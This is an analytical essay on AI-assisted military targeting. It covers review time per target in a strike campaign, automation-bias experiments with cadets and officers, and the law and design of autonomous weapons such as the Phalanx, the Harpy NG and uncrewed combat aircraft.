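American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The average time available to review each one is simple to calculate:

Time per target = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ targets

Ten reviewers working 12 hours each have 7,200 minutes between them, which gives 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Changing the number of reviewers or targets has a large effect:

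| Reviewers | Targets | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 72 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 43 seconds |
| 83 | 1,000 | 1 hour |

Bloomberg reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the war, which is similar to the drop from ten reviewers to one in the table. The table's numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets or for how long. If two people have to check each target, the time available for each check halves.

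The table may also understate the time available for review, because many of the 1,000 targets had been on the list for years and didn't have to be reviewed in one day. If ten reviewers had started a week earlier, they would have had about 50 minutes per target. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war. The pace also dropped after the first day. The total reached 13,000 after a month, or about 400 a day, which would have given the same ten reviewers about 17 minutes per target.

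Faster targeting can increase the number of mistakes by a larger factor than the number of strikes. Suppose 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong. With 100 targets, reviewers have time to catch 90% of the errors, so on average 0.1 wrong strikes go ahead. With 1,000 targets, the same reviewers are rushed and catch only half of the errors, so on average 5 wrong strikes go ahead, 50 times as many as before.

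An army can avoid much of this by hiring more reviewers. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of review in one day would take about 83 people working 12-hour shifts, which is few for the American military. The Pentagon instead cut its civilian-harm staff to fewer than 20 department-wide. The military could also have divided review time unevenly. If ten reviewers had spent one minute on each of 900 recently checked military sites, they would have had over an hour for each of the other 100 targets. With a rule that every old entry got the longer review, reviewers would probably have spotted the school.

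Reviewers can find a school's website in seven minutes if looking for one is part of their job, but even with more time, rereading the same database entry would not have been enough.

### Whether cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* that AI makes people more important in war. They distinguish prediction, which uses available data to estimate something unknown, from judgement, which involves deciding what matters. When a ship's crew must decide whether to fire, software might predict how likely an attack is, but people have to decide how to weigh the sailors' lives against the passengers', and whether to count the risk of starting a war.

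Prediction and judgement are complements in the economic sense, like petrol and cars. When petrol becomes cheaper, people drive more and a car is worth more to them. When prediction becomes easier, an army makes many more predictions, and someone has to decide what to do about each one. If a staff that could find ten targets a day can now find 1,000, it has to decide 1,000 times a day whether an attack is worth the harm.

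Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines could replace people where a problem is well defined and data is plentiful, but they think such cases are rare in war, where problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data is scarce. People therefore have to choose which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take. Even junior staff will need to understand local politics. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever enemy to change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it, so wars fought with AI could drag on without a clear result.

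The Iran war fits some of this. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the fighting continued into November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Choosing 13,000 targets efficiently had not shown whether hitting them would end the war. This is only weak support, since many wars dragged on before such software existed.

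Minab supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument more directly. The missing step was a decision to collect new data on a site whose entry was years old, which is the kind of judgement they have in mind. But armies don't necessarily acquire more judgement when it becomes more valuable. The Pentagon was buying faster prediction while dismissing the people whose job was to think about civilians. Their argument convincingly describes what armies need, but it doesn't predict what armies will do.

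### Where the choice is made

The argument also depends on being able to separate prediction from judgement, and targeting software often mixes them. Suppose that an engineer lowers the threshold for showing missile launchers on the map:

| Threshold | Lorries shown | Launchers | Other lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The change finds 30 more launchers and exposes 70 more harmless lorries to a possible attack. Accepting that trade-off is a moral and military judgement, although it may look like a technical choice. The officer who later approves each strike never sees the table. If Abraham's source is right, whoever counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data also made a judgement that no approving officer would see.

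Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies military AI, and other scholars describe this as distributed agency. On their view, people and software shape a decision together, so the real choice may not happen at the moment of approval. Software can shape the decision without intentions of its own, simply by determining which options people see and how those options look. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, can further reduce the approving officer's part in the decision. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

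The strike on Minab resulted from many people's decisions. Someone classified the compound as military, and someone else built two databases that didn't share information. Officials cut the review staff, and political leaders ordered a very large opening attack. Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that explains little about how a school came to be among the targets.

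Warships had similar problems long before AI. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes relied on a sailor's false report that the airliner was descending, so the sailor partly shaped his decision. But the sailor was in the same room, and Rogers could have asked him to read the altitude again. An officer using Maven may depend on a threshold that a contractor set months earlier, and may not know it exists. That threshold also affects every target on the list, whereas the sailor's mistake affected one aircraft.

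The strongest reason to be wary of distributed agency is that it can become an excuse. If everyone contributed a little, each can say the fault lay elsewhere, as Palantir did when it pointed to the data. But some contributions were much larger than others. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew their intelligence was out of date and chose to go ahead anyway, though they had the authority to wait. Distributed agency is a better reason to investigate more people than to blame any of them less.

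Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decided. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence after a notable strike. According to Cohen, nobody had asked them to do so for Minab by early July. An American official said the formal investigation had replaced that review. Central Command was restricting access to what the investigators had learned, even though other officers were still choosing targets in Iran.

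## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

An officer who approves strikes with the help of software can accept its advice when other evidence should have led the officer to reject it, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that the officer should have accepted, which is called algorithm aversion. Lawyers and ethicists who write about targeting software mostly worry about automation bias. The few experiments on soldiers support that worry less than one might expect, but they also leave out much of what makes a real strike hard to judge.

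### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, a participant looks at a picture of an aircraft and says whether it is friendly or hostile. An adviser, either a person or a program, then gives an answer, which the researchers have made right or wrong at random. The participant can keep the first answer or switch. Someone who was right and switches to a wrong answer shows automation bias, and someone who was wrong and refuses correct advice shows algorithm aversion.

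A single switch to a wrong answer isn't proof of bias, because following a good adviser sometimes leads to mistakes. Suppose the participant is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *r*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the adviser is:

*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

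| Participant's accuracy | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 75% | 25% | 57% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 31% | 68% |

When a participant and an adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right if it is more accurate overall. A participant who is right 75% of the time should therefore follow an adviser that is right 80% of the time, even though the adviser will be wrong in 43% of their disagreements. Before researchers call a switch to the adviser's answer biased, they need to know how good the participant is at the task and what the participant had reason to believe about the adviser.

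### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) is the largest study of this kind. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. They did five untimed practice rounds and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

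The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. In some rounds the participants got no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

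The curve is plausible, but it counts every switch, including sensible ones. The fall at the top is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions on AI correctly.

People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This roughly matches the formula, since a weak participant has more to gain from an adviser.

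### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

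The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They estimated how often each group switched to the AI's answer when that answer was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
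| Switched to wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.0% to 21.3% | 4.4% to 12.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these are shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those where the advice was right.

Wrong advice changed right answers more often than even the higher figures suggest, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so had no right answer to change. If people did as well in these rounds as they had in practice, wrong advice led cadets to change a right answer about 11% of the time and the public about 35%.

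Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, which includes teaching on AI, may explain the difference, but they accept that they cannot prove it. Within their statistical model, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. All were at an American military academy, 72% were men, and they took the survey three years later, when ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar.

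The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. A score of 52% on a question with two answers is close to chance, so many members of the public probably could not do the task. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The experiment gives useful evidence about automation bias but very little about algorithm aversion. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier AI rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. For the cadets, 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds, but the advice was right in only about half of those 516, or roughly 258. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds where the advice was right,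 although they had got 77% of the practice rounds right. The count must therefore include many rounds in which cadets already agreed with the advice and kept their answer.

Kahn and colleagues also offer the USS Vincennes as a historical case of aversion because, they say, its Aegis system had correctly identified flight 655 as an airliner. The example seems weak, because nobody had clearly given the crew a warning that they could reject.

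### Israeli personnel asked to approve a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve a strike using intelligence from either the software or human analysts.

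*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

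The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but it could also be reasonable caution. An officer should be surer of a target when a strike would kill more bystanders. Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 80% of the time. If a low-risk strike requires 60% confidence and a strike near a crowded market requires 85%, the officer will accept either source for the first but only the analysts for the second. The officer then prefers people only when the potential harm is high, which is close to what the experiment found. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on how accurate the software really is, which can't be determined from approval rates alone.

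Approval also depended on factors unrelated to the target. It was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's notes on the paper posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Both could be true, since survey participants don't have hundreds of other targets waiting or a commander asking why they are taking so long.

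### Australian trainees told to look for hostile intent

Only one of these experiments made hostile intent the condition for firing. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. The participant controlled a remote gun with a mouse and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels, right or wrong, like those an AI vision system would add, and others had none.

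The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves, and note that the instructions had warned trainees the labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The object in the stranger's hand mattered much more. In one set of clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees did far worse with the camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, as their format suggests, the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle but only about 29% of the time with the camera, even in the clearer footage, which means they shot about seven in ten of the people carrying cameras.

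*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, concludes that labels have no significant influence in simple situations where people feel confident in what they see. But the trainees' confidence about the camera clips was mostly misplaced, and correct labels did not noticeably help them, which makes the result more worrying than it first appears. The trainees' response looks like a better example of under-reliance than the West Point count, although they may have recognised the camera and still judged its owner hostile.

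### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges which AI systems they would trust in strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, in which each description of a system combines randomly chosen features so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier account from the Modern War Institute, reports nine features, covering how forces use the system, what results it produces and who oversees it.

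Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it, and when it was subject to international oversight. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. They do so only partly, because an officer who sincerely prefers human control may still accept a recommendation without checking it after reviewing dozens that night.

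### What carries over to a real decision

The researchers know the right answer in the aircraft test, but a crew judging hostile intent usually can't find out who was right until it is too late. The Australian experiment avoided this problem by scripting the stranger's behaviour, so the right decision depended largely on what the stranger was holding. None of these studies shows how people respond when software predicts that a correctly identified aircraft is about to attack.

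The aircraft test also leaves out some of the consequences of a decision to fire. It counts mistaking a friend for an enemy as no worse than the opposite error, but a captain who thinks an aircraft may be an airliner might rightly refuse to act on advice that is usually correct.

Participants in the aircraft test also received wrong advice about half the time. An army would not knowingly buy a system that bad, so the test is probably a poor guide to how people treat a good one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong, officers who accept wrong advice at the cadets' rate of 8% would let about one error through. Nearly all ten could get through if officers have stopped checking after months of good advice.

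None of the aircraft rounds tested what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and it may be the more important kind of error in targeting. By one account of the strike on the Minab school, staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't.

Real officers may also be tired, and they work within a chain of command. Each cadet in the West Point survey answered alone, in a median of 12 minutes. The survey included time pressure, but no superior wanted a particular answer, and no team had already spent a day preparing the target. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust a system more than is warranted, in which case even an unbiased officer would pass on its mistakes. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

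These omissions could affect the results in different ways. Fear of killing civilians could make officers more careful than cadets earning course credit, while exhaustion could make them less careful. The percentages therefore can't be taken as error rates for real strikes.

### Remedies

There is some evidence that training helps, but it comes only from comparing cadets with civilians. The Army could test this properly by giving a randomly chosen half of a class a course on AI advice before everyone takes the aircraft test. The content of the course would matter, because the nine-country curve suggests that a short introduction could make people rely on AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes, and because the Army had trained its Patriot operators to trust their system.

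Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it had not, while the description made little difference to the public. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, so the ratio between these two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust, but they had made the advice wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the description gave the cadets no information about the adviser's accuracy. Responding to such claims would be useful in service if they were true. A specific figure, such as "right in 82% of tests at this range", would probably help more, but none of these studies tested one.

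In the Israeli study, more detailed explanations closed the gap between software and human analysts, which supports using explanations to correct under-reliance. It doesn't show that participants became better at telling good targets from bad ones. Explanations can also make wrong recommendations more persuasive, and research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust. The same research supports designs that make people check the advice independently.

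Asking officers to judge before they see the machine's advice is a sensible remedy for automation bias, but it is unproven. Every participant in the aircraft test judged first, so the researchers had no comparison group. For the same reason, the test may understate automation bias in targeting, where an officer often sees the software's label first. To test the remedy, researchers could easily show the advice first to half of the participants.

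Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, have more confidence in practice with a particular system. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from small cues what the animal is about to do without seeing inside its head. They also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and say that the right decision is sometimes to take a nap. On their view, a commander should normally avoid a system whose workings nobody can inspect, but might let one intercept incoming missiles if the alternative is being too overloaded to judge anything well.

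They offer an argument but no experiment. The advice about rest is easy to accept, but the comparison with an animal handler is weaker, because a handler usually finds out quickly when a dog has made a mistake. An officer may never learn that a target was wrong, especially if the usual review doesn't take place, as after Minab. Officers who get little feedback could use a system for years and grow more comfortable with it without learning when to doubt it.

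## Autonomous weapons and decisions made before the target appears

An officer who approves strikes from a list sees each target first, even if only briefly, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon does so before seeing the target, which its sensors may find several hours later. Lawyers disagree about whether using a weapon this way complies with the laws of war, and about who is to blame when it kills someone nobody meant to kill.

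### Target profiles

A person using most guns or bombs chooses the place and time of the attack, whereas a person using an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of thing to attack, and the place and time depend on where and when one turns up. The British campaign group Article 36 drew this contrast in *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target.

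Landmines have the simplest target profiles. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above about 150 kg. Anti-personnel mines are designed for soldiers, but most children and goats are also heavy enough to set them off. Other weapons respond to the heat of an engine, the sound of a ship or the signal of a radar. A profile always approximates what people want to hit, so the weapon will miss real targets if the profile is too narrow and hit other things if it is too broad.

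An attack with such a weapon goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers encode the profile and test what matches it.
2. A commander chooses the weapon, the area and the duration, and judges what else in the area might match.
3. Someone activates the weapon.
4. Its computer repeatedly compares sensor readings with the profile.
5. A match triggers the attack, without anyone looking at the reading.

The area and duration can matter as much as the target profile. Suppose a weapon picks out vehicles to attack by their engine heat, and on average one civilian lorry enters each 10 square kilometres every ten hours. If lorries arrive at random, the chance that at least one will match the profile while the weapon is active is 1 − e^(−*rate* × *hours*), where *rate* is the average number of lorries entering the whole area per hour.

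| Area | Active for 1 hour | Active for 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 10% | 59% |
| 40 km² | 33% | 97% |

A commander can therefore make the same weapon much safer with a timer and a smaller search area. But the commander has to know that lorries match the target profile and how many use the road. If engineers tested the weapon only on tanks, nobody could tell the commander that lorries match too. Article 36 points out that machine learning makes this harder, because objects that the software mistakes for a target may look nothing like one to a person.

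A commander who uses an autonomous weapon decides in advance which objects are worth attacking and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Unless someone is watching and can stop the attack, nobody asks whether a particular aircraft means to attack, notices that a soldier has put his hands up, or reconsiders at noon whether a target that was worth attacking at nine still is.

Engineers could restore some of this by adding exceptions to the profile, such as "not if the vehicle carries a red cross". Article 36 objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas an exception protects only what the sensors recognise. This is a good reason not to rely on exceptions, but it doesn't justify leaving them out.

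### Ship guns, radar-hunting drones and uncrewed fighters

American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down missiles without an order for each burst. In automatic mode, it detects fast objects approaching the ship and fires at those it calculates could hit the ship. Its effective range is about 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 280 metres a second covers in just over five seconds. A person could hardly judge anything in that time, so the captain's main decision is when to switch to automatic mode.

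Leaving a Phalanx gun on standby and setting it to automatic both carry risks. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark had left its Phalanx on standby, and the gun did not fire at the incoming Iraqi missiles. In February 1991 the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse enemy radar. The gun fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. The target profile contains nothing about hostile intent. This rarely matters, because a missile heading for the ship is already a hostile act, but a friendly jet on the wrong path could also match the profile.

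The Israeli Harpy NG is a weapon that attacks radars. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description of it circling for up to nine hours over an area that a person has chosen and striking radars that match its settings. Staff choose those settings before launch, and launching it is normally the last human decision, so nobody checks whether the radar it finds is beside a hospital. The same manufacturer sells the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can call off the attack, so leaving an operator out of the Harpy NG's final decision to strike was a design choice.

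The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. In July 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A became the first of them to fire a missile, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril told Breaking Defense that its software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). General Atomics' YFQ-42A made a similar shot in November, and both designs are in production (Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026). These tests had no real aircraft to identify, so they showed mainly that the drones can launch a missile on command. An Australian drone had already hit a real target aircraft in December 2025.

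The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the program's aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes a general who says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot chooses one aircraft as the target and the software handles the manoeuvring and launch. They would be much harder to reconcile if a pilot could authorise attacks on anything labelled hostile in an area of airspace for the next ten minutes, because that pilot would have activated an autonomous weapon. The Air Force has not announced any such plan, and its wording seems to rule one out.

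| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy NG | Uncrewed combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the target | Engineers, by speed and course | Staff, by radar signal | A pilot or other operator, by choosing a track |
| Last human decision to attack | Switching to automatic | Launch | The order to engage |
| Time from then to the attack | Seconds to hours | Up to nine hours | Seconds to minutes |
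| Can a person still stop it? | Yes, with seconds to react | Normally not | Yes, until the missile leaves |
| Who judges hostile intent | Nobody | Nobody | The operator, if the situation requires it |

The pilot will judge attacks less well if there is too little time to consider them. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force procurement officer, warned on 1 December that "we risk drowning people in the data". Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter. Suppose each drone needs a firing decision every two minutes and the pilot spends 15 seconds on each decision. Three drones would take up 45 seconds of every two minutes, while eight would take up the full two minutes and leave no time for flying. A pilot in that position would be tempted to approve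 attacks in batches.

### Whether a machine can follow a commander's intent

Officers could give a machine more freedom if it understood what they were trying to achieve. Armies already do this with people through "commander's intent", a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. The term refers to the purpose of one's own side, not to hostile intent. Subordinates use the statement when the plan stops working. A lieutenant ordered to seize a bridge so that tanks can cross a river should look for a ford if the bridge has been destroyed. If the tanks have gone elsewhere, the lieutenant should ask whether anyone still needs the bridge before losing soldiers over it.

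People already give machines an intent, in a limited sense. Jensen borrows a definition under which an autonomous weapon has "an intent", meaning an encoded goal, purpose or task, and can act to further it. A Harpy, for example, has the task of destroying radars. Suppose its commander launched it to clear the way for bombers, which then turned back. A human crew would probably go home if they heard this, but the Harpy would keep searching for radars.

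A test in early October 2026 went a little further. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes an F-22 pilot giving a YFQ-44A "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The article doesn't include the directives. If they were orders such as "search that area", the pilot delegated a task and left the route to the software. That is useful, but it is much less than the pilot and the software sharing a purpose.

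A better test would give the software an order and the reason for it, then change the situation so that the two conflict. Testers would see whether it looked for the ford, abandoned a pointless attack and asked for instructions when it was unsure. Current language models can read a statement of purpose and suggest sensible alternatives, so they might pass. But passing a written exercise would not show that they could do the same with poor sensors, a broken radio link and an enemy trying to fool them.

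Even if software could judge which targets serve the commander's purpose, giving it more freedom to choose them would make it harder for the commander to foresee what it will attack. For this reason, the campaign group Article 36 wants a ban on weapons that change their own target profiles after activation. Armed forces could avoid much of this problem by letting the software cancel attacks that no longer serve the commander's purpose, but not add targets. An enemy who learned to trigger cancellations would save some targets, but this would not kill more bystanders.

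### Open skies and crowded streets

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in a battle in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. About twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks that soldiers can weigh context and social cues, whereas software only compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data won't change this.

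Ramos's story supports only part of this. He had experience, good troops and several sources that agreed, and he still made the wrong decision. He accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the sources, which is an argument for giving officers such software as an adviser. The story shows a person taking responsibility, since Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his, but it doesn't show that a person would make fewer mistakes than a machine.

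He is right that identification is usually easier in the sky than in a street, but the sky can be cluttered too. The RAF Tornado, the two airliners and the American F/A-18 were all in the air when crews mistook them for threats. The number of harmless objects that match the target profile matters more than the terrain. In the middle of an ocean during a war there may be none, but in 1988 the Gulf had a busy airport near the open water. Even in a clear sky, identifying an aircraft does not establish why it is approaching, so the case for autonomy in the air is strongest against missiles or in open war, when intent matters less.

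An uncrewed weapon in a street has an important advantage because it can wait without endangering a crew. Under the earlier formula for when to fire, it should never fire first if only a machine is in danger, since holding fire puts no lives at risk. Few soldiers at a checkpoint would accept that rule for themselves, and an army that adopted it for machines would have to accept losing some of them. The rule stops working once the machine is protecting people.

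### Surrender and the duty to distinguish

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and to attack only the military targets. Critics say that autonomous weapons cannot do this reliably. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood (2026) replies that the duty binds people, not weapons. A shell can't tell a soldier from a shopkeeper, but an army may lawfully fire one at a fort, though not at a crowded market. Similarly, even a crude autonomous weapon could be lawful where there are no civilians.

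Wood argues that recognising surrender doesn't require knowing what a soldier is thinking. The treaty protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and fighters do that with recognised signals such as raised hands or a white flag. Ships can lower their flags and aircraft can waggle their wings. The argument is largely convincing, because someone who surrenders wants the enemy to understand, whereas someone planning an attack usually wants to hide it. Surrender should therefore be much easier for software to recognise than hostile intent.

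It still needs the right sensor and good tests. A Harpy's receiver can detect a radar but not a white flag. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) includes questions for testers about whether a recognition system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether disguises fool it.

Wounded soldiers may be unable to signal anything. The law protects those whom an attacker should recognise as unable to defend themselves, and Wood notes that what an attacker should recognise depends on what the attacker can see. Infantry in a trench can see far more than a pilot flying over it. Under a rule from a war-crimes trial after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

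It is unclear whose information should count when a weapon is autonomous. A drone's camera may record a soldier dropping his rifle while nobody is watching the feed. The commander decided at launch, when the soldier was still fighting. On Wood's reasoning, the commander may have done nothing wrong, like a gunner whose shell lands on someone who surrendered while it was in the air. But this comparison weakens the longer the drone flies, because a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute and a loitering drone may be there for hours.

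Wood's main example compares a guided bomb with a small armed drone. The target is a command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. Wood supposes that the centre's military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The bomb would kill everyone inside. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so it would probably shoot three to five of the civilians. If the bomb is lawful, Wood argues, the drone must be too. And since attackers have to keep civilian deaths as low as they can, they would have to use the drone.

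One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, while the drone aims at the cleaner. Wood replies that the attacker aims at the command centre either way, and that the drone isn't an agent with aims of its own. The cleaner would surely prefer the drone. But the argument depends on the estimate of three to five deaths. If that estimate came from engineers' measurements in a mock-up and the true figure is nine, most of the advantage disappears. If the drone also strays past its boundary, it may encounter dozens of office workers next door.

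Wood is less convincing about the air, claiming that military aircraft are easy to distinguish because they fly far faster than airliners and carry IFF. But fighters often cruise at similar speeds to airliners, and the Tornado's IFF failed. Wood is more cautious about wars against fighters without uniforms, where forces would treat everyone as a civilian until they visibly joined the fighting. A careful program would therefore let many lookouts and bomb-layers go, and it would still need to recognise a weapon. A camera that mistakes a mop for a rifle could also have mistaken the Afghan women's sickles for weapons.

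### Whether precautions require a human judgement

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out precautions for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from an attack that would cause excessive harm. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

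The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says people have to make these judgements in light of the circumstances. Jensen, an American law professor, thinks the rules require a particular analysis but don't specify who or what carries it out. He would want armies to use software if it did the analysis better than an officer. Governments disagreed in 2019. Greece and Germany said the law requires some human control. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon by hand. Britain said direct human involvement in every action might not be practical, and wanted safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use.

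The phrase "those who plan or decide" does not settle whether a person must make the decision. It seems to refer to people, but the drafters had no reason to consider anything else. They argued about rank, and the Swiss delegation worried that the phrase would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors.

A more useful question is whether the analysis has a right answer. Engineers can measure how often software correctly identifies a tank, because a vehicle either is a tank or isn't. But there is no right answer, or at least none that anyone can look up, to whether twelve civilian deaths would be "excessive". Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the law may be deliberately vague to leave room for judgement. If so, software that learns from labelled examples would have no agreed labels to learn from. Engineers could train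 it to agree with experienced commanders, but the commanders may disagree with one another. Jensen's argument therefore works well for identifying a target but badly for deciding how many civilian deaths to accept in attacking it, a limit that somebody still has to choose.

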